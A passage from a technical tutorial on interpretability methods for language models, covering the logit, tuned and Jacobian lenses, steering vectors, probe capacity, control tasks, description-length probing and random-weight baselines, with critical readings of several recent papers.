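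A curve has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because one number specifies a position on it, but it can span many linear dimensions. In Llama 3.2, the probe directions for the nine means spread over more dimensions with depth, except at the last layer, although the researchers varied only one quantity. For a concept with two classes, a researcher can always compute the difference of means, and it may work well. If the labels divide up a graded quantity, such as mild and strong sentiment, the researcher can check for curvature by training a probe on neighbouring grades and testing it on more distant ones.

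## Reading a concept through the model's output vocabulary

To predict the next token, a language model multiplies the last layer's activation by an output matrix, which has one row for each item in the vocabulary. Researchers can apply the same matrix at an earlier layer to see which words score highest there, without any labels or training. This method, called the logit lens, shows at which layer a given word starts to score highly. It is useful when the concept corresponds to a particular word, such as the answer to "Paris is the capital of", but much less useful for a concept like past tense, which many different words share.

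### The logit lens

The model's final scores, or logits, depend on the activation at layer $\ell$ and on everything that later blocks add to it:

$$\mathrm{logits} = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} \mathrm{block}_k\Big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the output matrix, norm is the model's final normalisation and $\mathrm{block}_k$ is the output of block $k$. The lens leaves out the sum:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

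The method comes from a 2020 blog post about GPT-2, in which the lens predictions moved fairly steadily towards the final one with depth.

The logit lens is a linear probe whose weights come from the model. Gemma 2 and many other recent models normalise a vector by dividing it by its root mean square and multiplying each coordinate by a learned gain $g$. The division doesn't affect which token ranks first, so token $a$ beats token $b$ exactly when

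$$(u_a - u_b)^\top (g \odot h_\ell) > 0$$

where $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the tokens' rows in the output matrix and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. A trained probe can use any direction, including this one. If the lens separates two answers, then the concept is linearly accessible. If it fails, a different direction may still work.

### Early layers and the tuned lens

The lens often produces nonsense in early layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons. First, skipping the later blocks assumes that they add nothing on average, but the model may rely on them to add much the same vector every time. Second, the layout of the activations changes with depth, and values in a few dimensions can become very large partway through, as they do at layer 4 of Pythia 12B. The final normalisation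 and the output matrix are fitted to the last layer, so activations from layer 4 are unlike the input they normally receive.

In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. It also favoured certain words regardless of the text. Averaged over many texts, its predictions differed from the model's by 4–5 bits at most layers, whereas the average predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ from each other by only 0.0068 bits. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top word was often just the input token in more than half of the layers. A word that the lens gives at an early layer may therefore only repeat the input.

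Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer:

$$\mathrm{tuned}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

They fitted the matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ on about 66 million tokens of general text, minimising the divergence

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q_\ell) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q_\ell(v)}$$

between the model's final prediction $p$ and the lens prediction $q_\ell$. The training uses no concept labels, so the correction cannot learn a researcher's task from them. It greatly reduced the bias and brought the predictions closer to the final ones at every depth.

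Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compared lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the tuned lens's matrix $A_\ell$ hardly changes the activation in the first third of the model. Almost all of the improvement over the logit lens there comes from the bias $b_\ell$, which is the same for every text. The bias can stop the lens from favouring the wrong words, but it adds no information about whether a text is about France or Japan. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the tuned lens shows facts emerging much earlier than the logit lens suggests, but this result makes that conclusion doubtful for the earliest layers.

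### Concepts with a one-token answer

The logit lens suits concepts that can be expressed as the next word after a prompt. For example, the answer to "The past tense of go is" is "went", and a researcher can follow the rank of "went" through the layers. The tokenizer can still cause errors. Mistral-7B encodes a digit as a space marker followed by the digit, so a program that checks the first token of the answer looks for the space marker instead of the digit. Longer words appear only in pieces. Gurnee and colleagues found "black" where the model seemed to represent "blackmail", and "phot" for "photosynthesis".

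The lens works poorly for properties of a text that the model is not about to name, such as its tense, sentiment or truth. A researcher can add a question that calls for a one-token answer ("Is this statement true or false?"). The curve then shows the layer at which the model prepares that answer at the end of the prompt, which may be much later than the layer at which the statement's own tokens carry the information.

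### Comparing the lens with a trained network

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, tests how early the correct answer can be read with the lens and whether the lens's accuracy predicts where an intervention will work. The main experiments use Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers numbered from 0. Lens accuracy is the share of prompts for which the correct answer ranks first among about 256,000 tokens, so guessing would score close to zero.

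Billa compares the lens with a small network that corrects the activation before it reaches the output matrix:

$$\hat h_\ell = h_\ell + f_\theta(h_\ell)$$

The network $f_\theta$ is an MLP with 512 hidden units and about 2.4 million weights. Billa trained a separate one at each layer on the correct answers to 80% of the prompts. There were five families of prompts:

| Family and example | Prompts | Model's own accuracy | Best lens accuracy (layer) | Best MLP accuracy | MLP first exceeds 50% | Lens first exceeds 10% |
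|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence: "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," | 433 | 0.778 | 0.711 (24) | 0.954 | Layer 1 | Layer 19 |
| Geography: "Paris is the capital of" | 564 | 0.601 | 0.280 (25) | 1.000 | Layer 7 | Layer 22 |
| Arithmetic: "2 + 5 =" | 831 | 0.657 | 0.686 (23) | 0.904 | Layer 11 | Layer 21 |
| Word transformation: "The opposite of hot is" | 506 | 0.623 | 0.512 (24) | 0.647 | Layer 19 | Layer 18 |
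| Analogy: "hot is to cold as big is to" | 348 | 0.716 | 0.451 (24) | 0.629 | Layer 20 | Layer 17 |

For arithmetic, the lens goes from nothing to its peak within four layers, while MLP accuracy hardly changes:

| Layer | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lens | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.264 | 0.545 | 0.686 | 0.643 | 0.573 |
| MLP | 0.880 | 0.868 | 0.898 | 0.874 | 0.904 | 0.886 | 0.880 | 0.850 |

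The value at layer 25 is odd because no blocks remain to leave out at the last layer, so the lens should match the model's own accuracy of 0.657. Billa attributes similar drops in Qwen and Pythia models to the normalisation mismatch, because they disappear with the tuned lens. The drop remains in Gemma, and Billa takes this as a sign that its last layer represents the answer differently. That wouldn't explain the drop, however, because the model computes its own answer from that layer with the same normalisation and matrix. One possible cause is that some software returns the last activation already normalised, and normalising it again would change the scores. The late rise doesn't depend on this value. Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B showed it too, with lens accuracy at zero for the first 70–80% of the layers. So did Mamba-1.4B and RWKV-1.6B, which are not transformers.

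### Is the gap nonlinear?

Billa calls the distance between the two onsets the crystallisation gap and reads it as a sign that the model first encodes the answer nonlinearly. But the MLP differs from the lens both in being nonlinear and in being trained on the task, and the training alone could produce a large gap.

Suppose the output vectors for "odd" and "even" are $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, while a layer represents odd numbers as $(0, 1)$ and even ones as $(0, -1)$. A linear probe on the second coordinate is always right, but the lens gives both words a score of zero. A trained MLP could move the second coordinate into the first and reach 100% accuracy. The gap in accuracy between the MLP and the lens would then be as wide as possible, even though the layer represents the concept linearly.

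The MLP also seems to learn part of the task. On geography it answers every prompt correctly, while the full model answers only 60% correctly. Unlike the model, the MLP was trained on the answers that occur in the family. In the sequence family, the last word determines the next one, so an MLP at layer 1 could learn from its training prompts that "Thursday" follows "Wednesday" before the model has computed this. Billa's formula for MLP accuracy averages over all the prompts, and the paper does not state that the results come only from the 20% held out from training. Control tasks address this kind of problem more generally.

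Billa also trained a linear probe, which is a fairer comparison. The probe, a logistic regression, exceeded 93% accuracy at every layer in all five families. Taken at face value, this result contradicts the nonlinear reading, because it means the answers are linearly accessible throughout the model. Billa dismisses it because a linear rule in 2,304 dimensions can separate any two groups. That is true of the training texts, but Billa used five-fold cross-validation, and random labels would not give high accuracy on held-out texts.

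The paper describes the probe as separating two groups, apparently the prompts with one chosen answer, such as "9" or "November", and all the others. If so, the groups are very unequal, and always predicting "other" would be right for 88% of the arithmetic prompts, 90% in geography, 98% in the sequence family and 99% in the remaining two. An accuracy above 93% would then show little, and in early layers any accuracy beyond that baseline may come from the words in the prompts.

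The tuned lens gives firmer evidence. In Billa's experiments it moved the onset 2–5 layers earlier, and for geography at layer 22 it raised accuracy from 0.260 to 0.698. A substantial part of the gap at that layer is therefore linear information that the output matrix alone misses. Billa takes the remaining gap as proof of nonlinear encoding, but it could also arise because the MLP is fitted to a single family, while the tuned lens learns one correction for all kinds of text. Replacing the MLP with a linear map $A h_\ell + b$, fitted on the same answers and tested on the same held-out prompts, would distinguish the two explanations. The paper does not report this test. Without it, a large gap shows that the answer is not yet aligned with the output matrix, but not whether the answer is linearly separable.

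### Steering and lens accuracy

Billa then tested whether lens accuracy predicts the effect of steering. In each family, Billa chose one target answer and subtracted the mean activation for prompts with other answers from the mean activation for prompts with that answer. Adding this difference to the activations of the other prompts at a given layer should make the target answer more probable, and the increase in probability measures the effect.

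In the first layers the effect was zero. At layer 13, the middle of the model, it was zero in four families and 0.006 in arithmetic, even though the logistic probe exceeded 93% there. In a separate demonstration, Billa steered prompts about London towards "Paris". When steered at layer 22, Gemma-2-2B output that Big Ben is in "the heart of Paris", but steering at layer 13 did not change its text.

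Across the 26 layers, lens accuracy and steering effect rose together. Both rise with depth, so Billa computed a second correlation that controls for layer number. The last column below concerns sensitivity, which is how much a small random change at a layer alters the model's logits.

| Family | Lens accuracy and steering | The same, controlling for depth | Sensitivity and steering |
|---|---|---|---|
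| Word transformation | 0.871 | 0.809 | −0.744 |
| Sequence | 0.814 | 0.869 | −0.830 |
| Arithmetic | 0.719 | 0.688 | −0.990 |
| Analogy | 0.866 | 0.647 | −0.923 |
| Geography | 0.758 | 0.372 | −0.729 |
| All five together | 0.777 | 0.507 | −0.706 |

The drop from 0.777 to 0.507 is large, although the two numbers are not strictly comparable because the first uses ranks and the second raw values. A correlation of 0.507 corresponds to about a quarter of the variance left after controlling for depth. Even this may be too high, because the control removes only a straight-line trend, while both curves stay near zero and then climb steeply. Two measures that are 0 up to layer 20 and 1 afterwards would have a depth-controlled correlation of 1, even if nothing else connected them. Sensitivity to random changes, which is unrelated to any particular answer, tracked steering more closely than the lens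 did in three of the five families.

In every family, steering at the layer with the highest lens accuracy, excluding the last layer, gave the strongest or nearly the strongest effect. Always steering at the second-to-last layer did exactly as well in three families and somewhat worse in arithmetic (0.120 against 0.130) and geography (0.066 against 0.084). Steering at the layer where the logistic probe was most accurate gave an effect of only 0.004 for sequences, instead of 0.350. For arithmetic it still gave 0.113 of a possible 0.130, so Billa's statement that the effect at the probe's layer is near zero does not hold generally. The effect sizes are uncertain, since another table in the paper lists the arithmetic effect at layer 23 as 0.239.

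Some agreement between lens and steering is expected because both depend on the model's output matrix. A vector added near the end of the model passes through few further blocks before it reaches that matrix, so it raises the probability of whichever words the matrix assigns to it. Billa offers this as the explanation for the correlation. It is a good explanation, but it makes the correlation evidence about alignment with the output rather than about where the model represents the answer. Steering behaved differently for refusal, which has no single answer word, and already worked at layer 8 of 16 in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

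Billa also wanted to know which concepts respond to steering at all. The five families differ too much in format for a comparison, so Billa built 25 more, each with two one-token answers such as "Europe" and "Asia" and about 88 prompts per answer. In five models, from Pythia-2.8B to Llama-3.1-8B, the highest lens accuracy of a family had a rank correlation of 0.86–0.91 with its strongest steering effect. Part of this is a floor effect: many families have a lens accuracy and a steering effect that are both close to zero, and these alone produce a high correlation. Among families with lens accuracy above 0.1, the results were:

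| Model | All two-answer families | Lens accuracy above 0.1 | Families left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.86 | 0.50 | 9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.86 | 0.52 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.86 | 0.93 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | 0.86 | 13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 0.84 | 14 |

With 9 or 12 families, a correlation of about 0.5 could easily arise by chance. In the other three models, the lens seems to distinguish concepts that steer well from those that steer weakly. Some concepts steer weakly even though the lens reads them fairly well. For odd and even numbers in Gemma-2-2B, for example, lens accuracy reached 0.265, but steering raised the target's probability by only 0.006. When Billa applied the output matrix to the steering direction itself, more than 13,000 other tokens scored higher than "odd".

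Billa recommends the logit lens for choosing a steering layer and the tuned lens for finding where a concept emerges. On Gemma-2-2B, steering at the layer chosen with the tuned lens achieved 8% of the best possible effect for analogies and 47% for sequences.

### Words the model could say later

Both lenses look for the next token. Gurnee and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, wanted to detect concepts that a model could put into words at some later point. Their Jacobian lens starts from the effect of a small change in an activation on the model's final activations, at the same position and at all later ones. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts to get one matrix per layer:

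$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The expectation runs over prompts and over positions $t' \ge t$. If $J_\ell$ leaves every vector unchanged, this is the logit lens.

On a depth scale from 0 to 100, the Jacobian lens gave meaningful words in Claude Sonnet 4.5 from about 38, and the next token dominated its readings from about 92. The logit lens became useful only from about 62. On one prompt, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then the answer "red". The logit lens gave fragments below depth 58, and the tuned lens showed "red" from depth 38 onwards without showing "Mars" first. The tuned lens is trained to predict the final output, so an answer that appears early in its readings may be a prediction based on early clues.

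The depth also depends on which word the researcher follows. When Claude Opus 4.5 was given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate result 21 reached the top of the ranking at a depth of around 71, and 42 followed about eight points later. The answer, 49, reached the top only in the final layers. Billa's arithmetic curves track only the answer, so they don't show the depth at which intermediate results appear.

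Gurnee and colleagues warn that the empty first third may be a failure of the lens. To check the boundary without the lens, they blended the input embeddings of two countries in varying proportions. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country's to the other's as the proportions changed. From a depth of about 38, it stayed close to one country's, then switched abruptly to the other's. The model's processing does change there, but the early layers aren't empty, because two countries' names have different vectors from the embedding onward and a linear probe could tell them apart at depth 0.

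The Jacobian lens can read only a small part of what the model represents. In vectors that represent whole concepts, the readable part accounted for a median of 6–7% of the variance, but it mattered far more than that share suggests when the model had to name something. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and swapped that item's vector for another's. Swapping only the readable part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the rest of the vector.

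A lens and a probe can give very different results for the same concept, as they do for past tense. Gurnee and colleagues built a difference-of-means probe for past tense and removed from it the directions that the Jacobian lens reads. Sentences actually written in the past tense raised the probe's output by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down in the lens ranking. When they told the model to imagine that a present-tense sentence was in the past, "past" rose in the lens ranking and the probe's output hardly changed. In a related test, the model continued a past-tense passage correctly without "past" ever appearing near the top of the lens ranking. The word did appear for the same passage when the prompt included a question about when the events took place. A researcher using a lens to locate tense could therefore find it at a different depth, or not at all, depending on the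 question in the prompt, even when the tense of the text is the same.

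## Checking whether the probe could have learned the task by itself

Billa dismissed a linear probe with over 93% accuracy because a linear rule in 2,304 dimensions can separate any two groups of prompts. This is a concern about capacity, the range of labellings that a given kind of probe can fit. A probe with enough capacity might learn the task from its training labels and use the activations for little more than telling the texts apart. Its accuracy would then be weak evidence about the layer.

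### How many labellings a linear rule can fit

A linear rule is weak in two dimensions. A straight line can produce 14 of the 16 ways to sort the four corners of a square into two classes. It can't produce the two XOR labellings, which put diagonally opposite corners in the same class and adjacent corners in different classes.

Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gives the general count, which several mathematicians had proved before. The number of two-class labellings of $p$ points that a linear rule with $N$ free weights can separate is

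$$C(p, N) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\binom{p-1}{i}$$

A probe on $d$-dimensional activations has $N = d + 1$, because the constant counts as a weight. The points must be in general position, meaning no three lie on a line, no four in a plane, and so on. For the square, $N = 3$ and the formula gives $2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14$.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves the formula by adding one point at a time. If a boundary that separates the old points can pass through the new one, a tiny shift puts the new point on either side, so the old labelling gives rise to two new ones. Otherwise it gives rise to one. Forcing the boundary through a point uses up one free weight, so

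$$C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N-1)$$

Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, so a probe with a constant can separate every labelling of up to 2,305 texts. For 4,610 texts it can separate exactly half of all labellings. It can separate more than 99.9% of them with 5% fewer texts, but less than 0.1% with 5% more. Billa's five main families had between 348 and 831 prompts each, far fewer than 2,305.

The count does not depend on how far apart the points lie. A probe may therefore separate random labels using directions in which the activations hardly vary. This requires large weights, which is one reason to penalise them. But even the difference of means, which has no weights to optimise, can fit random labels. If activations vary equally and independently in $d$ dimensions, it classifies about $\Phi(\sqrt{d/n})$ of its own $n$ training texts correctly. For 500 texts in 2,304 dimensions, that is about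 98%.

These figures all describe training accuracy. Cover also asked when the training labels determine the label of a new point. A new point is ambiguous if some separating boundaries put it in one class and some in the other. For random separable labellings in high dimensions, nearly every new point is ambiguous until there are two training points per dimension. With $r > 2$ points per dimension, the ambiguous share is about $1/(r-1)$. Reducing it to 10% in 2,304 dimensions would take about 25,000 texts. Real classes form clusters, and training tends to put the boundary midway between them. Cover left out both effects, so a real concept may need far fewer texts.

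### Random labels on new text

If a researcher gives every text a random label from two balanced classes, the label of a test text is independent of the training set. Any probe therefore scores 50% on average on the test texts, whatever its capacity.

Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, ran this check on probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy in seven models. They trained the investigation probes on 70% of a dataset of 8,296 short texts. Llama-3-8B has 4,096 dimensions, enough for a linear rule to separate practically any labelling of those roughly 5,800 texts. Yet when they randomised the training labels, accuracy on the real test set fell to about 50% at every layer of every model. It also fell to about 50% when they kept the labels but replaced the training texts with random tokens. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic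 probes* (2020) finds these two kinds of control equivalent as long as they are random.

Abdelwahab and colleagues take the drop to 50% to show that their probes had not learned the concepts on their own. This is weak support for their claim, because a very large neural network would also have scored 50%. They acknowledge in their limitations that some of the accuracy may still come from the probe.

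Random labels are a meaningful test when each word keeps the same label in the training and test sets. If every occurrence of "dog" is labelled "adverb", a probe that memorises this in training will also label "dog" correctly in new sentences.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019) built the tests in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* on this idea. They probed ELMo, a language model from before transformers became dominant, which has two recurrent layers on top of a layer of word vectors. The main task was to identify the part of speech of each word in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of grammatically annotated English sentences. The task used 45 tags and 39,832 training sentences.

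For the control task, they drew one random tag for each word type and gave it to every occurrence of that word. They drew the tags in proportion to their real frequencies, so guessing was about as hard as in the real task. A probe can do well only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. The selectivity of a probe is

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

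On the first layer of ELMo, they found:

| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP beats the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real task and by more than 21 on the control task. Its small advantage in part-of-speech accuracy could therefore come from memorising more. The linear probe also memorises, since it gets 71% of the random tags right. Accuracy counts every occurrence of a word, so remembering the tags of a few hundred common words raises it considerably.

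Hewitt and Liang tried six ways of restricting the probes. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of the values during training, was the most popular method at the time. It did little to improve the selectivity of MLPs, and lowered it from 4.2 to 3.4 for an MLP with two hidden layers. Very small hidden layers, fewer training sentences and a penalty on large weights could all raise selectivity with little loss of accuracy, but only at some settings.

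Hewitt and Liang also ran a harder task, in which the probe has to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. The control task attached every occurrence of a given word to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, reached 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control. An MLP reached 92.3% and 93.0%, so its selectivity was slightly negative. Even after the probes were adjusted for selectivity, the most accurate one was an MLP, and Hewitt and Liang suggest that a bilinear function may miss some information about syntax. This is a reason to use an MLP when testing whether the information is there at all. A linear probe is the right choice for testing whether the information is linearly accessible, and a large gap in accuracy between the two probes is a reason to look for structure like XOR.

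The survey by Barez and colleagues describes a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs, but it omits the most important detail, which is whether each word type always gets the same label. If every input gets a fresh label, control accuracy is at chance at every layer, so selectivity is accuracy minus a constant and peaks at the same layer as accuracy. If labels are fixed by word type, control accuracy can vary with depth, so selectivity can peak at a different layer from accuracy.

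### Accuracy and selectivity at two layers of ELMo

It moved in ELMo. The first row below comes from a network with the same kind of recurrent layers but random weights, on top of ELMo's word vectors. All figures are for linear probes that predict parts of speech.

| Activations | Accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained recurrent layers | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
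| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Layer 1 has slightly higher accuracy, but layer 2 has much higher selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that this is because word identity is a strong clue to part of speech and is easier to read at layer 1, so a probe there can rely on it more. The probe at layer 2 reaches almost the same accuracy with less help from word identity, so it must rely more on information the model has computed from context.

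Layer 2's higher selectivity is a reason to doubt that layer 1 represents part of speech better, but not yet a reason to prefer layer 2. Selectivity rises by 5.4 points because accuracy on the control task falls by 6.0 points while accuracy on part of speech falls by 0.6. The whole gain therefore comes from word identity becoming harder to read. If word identity fades steadily with depth while the concept stays equally accessible, selectivity will rise with depth and peak at too late a layer. Researchers should therefore plot both accuracies as well as their difference.

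The pattern is also less consistent across probes and tasks than Hewitt and Liang say. On grammatical dependencies, the bilinear probe was slightly more selective at layer 1 (6.7) than at layer 2 (6.2), and 5.2 points more accurate.

### Measuring the effort a probe needs

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much a probe has to learn to reach its accuracy. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations of some texts, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they shared a trained probe that gave the correct label a probability $p$, Alice could send that label in $-\log_2 p$ bits. This is 1 bit when $p$ is 0.5, 0.15 bits when it is 0.9 and 3.3 bits when it is 0.1. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey it.

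The online code does this indirectly. Alice sends the first $t_1$ labels without any probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ classes. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses it to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels:

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

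Here $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels, and $t_S$ is the total number.

Suppose there are 800 texts in two classes. At layers A and B, the probe ends up equally good, at 0.2 bits per label after 400 training texts, but it learns faster at A:

| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Cost at layer A | Cost at layer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | nothing | 100 × 1 = 100 | 100 × 1 = 100 |
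| 101–200 | 100 | 100 × 0.3 = 30 | 100 × 0.9 = 90 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 200 × 0.2 = 40 | 200 × 0.6 = 120 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 400 × 0.2 = 80 | 400 × 0.2 = 80 |
| Total | | 250 bits | 390 bits |

The code is 140 bits shorter at layer A because the concept is easier for the probe to learn there. A researcher who trained probes on 400 texts and compared only their accuracy would see no difference between the layers.

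Their other method, the variational code, charges for the weights directly. It treats each weight as uncertain, with a distribution $\beta$ over the weights $\theta$, and measures how far training has moved this from a prior distribution $\alpha$ fixed in advance:

$$L = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)}\right]$$

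Voita and Titov applied both codes to the same model and tasks, using an MLP with two hidden layers. The code lengths below come from the variational code and are in thousands of bits. A code that treated all tags as equally likely would need about 5,100.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / control (%) | Code length, real / control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 |
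| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags need a much longer code. The variational method also removes hidden units the probe doesn't need. At layer 1, the probe's two hidden layers started with 1,000 units each and kept 55 and 35 for parts of speech, compared with 272 and 260 for the random tags.

The code for the real task is shortest at layer 1, so description length agrees with accuracy but not with selectivity. It also ranks the layers more consistently than accuracy does. Accuracy was higher at layer 1 with one random seed (97.48%, against 97.31% at layer 2) and higher at layer 2 with another (97.48%, against 97.38% at layer 1), while the order of the code lengths stayed the same over five seeds.

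Description length disagrees with selectivity because selectivity includes a comparison with memorising words, not because one measures bits and the other accuracy. Adding that comparison to description length, by subtracting the real code length from the control code length, gives 385 at layer 1 and 509 at layer 2, which also favours layer 2. Without the comparison, description length measures how easily a probe learns the task by any route, including word identity, and it still depends on the kind of probe. To measure linear accessibility, a researcher should compute the online code with a linear probe.

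### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel and colleagues reject the question of whether the representation encodes the concept or the probe has learned the task. They call it a false dichotomy. For a concept $T$ and a representation $R$, any probe $q$ gives a lower bound on the mutual information:

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label, and $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the probe's average loss. A probe with lower loss gives a tighter bound, however it achieves that loss.

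They also criticise control tasks directly. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same tag everywhere, which removes the ambiguity that makes the real task interesting. The best solution to a control task is a lookup table that guesses the most common tag for unknown words. Probes that are bad at memorising therefore score higher on selectivity, although knowing a language involves memorising many words.

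As an alternative, they propose control functions, which change the representation and keep the labels. The gain of $R$ over a reduced version $c(R)$ is

$$G = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R))$$

If $c$ replaces BERT's vector with one fixed vector per word, $G$ is the information that context adds. With fastText supplying the fixed vectors, the gain in English was 0.16 bits out of 3.61 for parts of speech and 0.55 out of 4.48 for grammatical dependencies. BERT improved on fastText in only five of eleven languages for parts of speech, but in all eleven for dependencies. The choice of labels therefore limits how much a probe could reveal about context. Pimentel and colleagues concede, however, that with perfect probes the gain describes the language rather than the model.

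Xu and colleagues' usable information measures how much the representation helps a chosen family of predictors. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that it reduces to ordinary mutual information when the family contains all possible functions. The strongest-probe argument is therefore correct for that family, but choosing a different family means asking a different question.

In the earlier XOR example, where one layer holds two features and the next adds their product, the two families give different results if all four combinations are equally common:

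| Family of predictors | Usable information before the product | After |
|---|---|---|
| All functions | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Linear rules with a logistic output | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The best logistic probe at the first layer gives every text a probability of 0.5, so it does no better than guessing. Pimentel and colleagues argue that a difference between layers that only a linear probe detects shows that the information is more accessible at one layer, not that it is missing from another. A researcher who wants to find where a concept is linearly accessible is looking for that difference. In a footnote, Pimentel and colleagues mention the work of Xu and colleagues as a possible way to define ease of extraction.

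Measuring usable information still requires controls. The best linear rule for predicting parts of speech may well use word identity, and everything it gains that way counts as usable.

The meaning of control accuracy is also open to dispute. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaces the separate classifier with a prompt, which reached 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real one. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another of the paper's tests had favoured it. The paper therefore questions whether control accuracy is due to the probe alone. The ELMo results support this doubt, because the same linear probe got 71.2% of the random tags right at one layer and 65.2% at the next. Control accuracy depends on both the probe's capacity and how easily it can recognise words in the activations.

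### Models with random weights

A probe on an untrained network shows how much accuracy is possible when the network has learned nothing. Zhang and Bowman used this baseline in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018). As Hewitt and Liang recount, untrained recurrent layers gave almost the same part-of-speech accuracy as trained ones. Clear differences appeared only when Zhang and Bowman trained the probes on less data. They also found that nearby words were easiest to identify from the untrained layers.

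Voita and Titov repeated the comparison on seven tasks. They kept ELMo's trained word vectors and replaced all the weights above them with random matrices that preserve lengths and angles:

| Task | Word vectors (%) | Random layer 1 (%) | Trained layer 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 91.3 | 95.7 | 97.8 |
| Dependencies | 80.9 | 90.3 | 94.0 |
| Semantic roles | 81.1 | 84.4 | 91.9 |
| Constituents | 75.9 | 77.6 | 86.4 |

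For dependencies, probe accuracy is 13.1 points higher on the trained layer than on the word vectors, but a layer with random weights already accounts for 9.4 of those points. Even an untrained layer mixes information from neighbouring words into each vector, and a probe can learn to use it. For constituents, random weights account for only 1.7 of 10.5 points. Two probe curves may therefore rise equally steeply after the embedding even though training explains most of the rise in one and little in the other.

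In the random network, accuracy and code length were nearly identical at layers 1 and 2. In the trained network, most tasks had longer codes at layer 2. So a difference between layers 1 and 2 is more likely to come from training than a difference between the word vectors and layer 1 is. The trained network usually had clearly shorter codes than the random one, but not always. For coreference at layer 2, the variational code was longer for the trained network (56.8 against 54.3 thousand bits), while the online code was shorter (55 against 65 thousand bits).

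### Running the checks at every layer

A researcher who already has the activations can run most of these checks at little extra cost:

1. Shuffle the labels over all the texts, retrain the probes and repeat many times. Pass every shuffle through the whole procedure, including the choice of the best layer. With 200 test texts and 32 layers whose results were independent, the best layer would average 57% on random labels. Real layers resemble one another, so the true figure is lower, and the shuffles reveal it.
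2. Give every word type one random label and keep it the same in the training and test sets. For a concept that belongs to whole statements, fix the label by something that recurs, such as the city or the template. Use the same number of texts and the same penalty as for the real probe.
3. Run the texts through a copy of the model with random weights. Keeping the trained embeddings isolates what the blocks have learned.
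4. Train each probe on, say, 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of the texts. The same runs can provide the online code.
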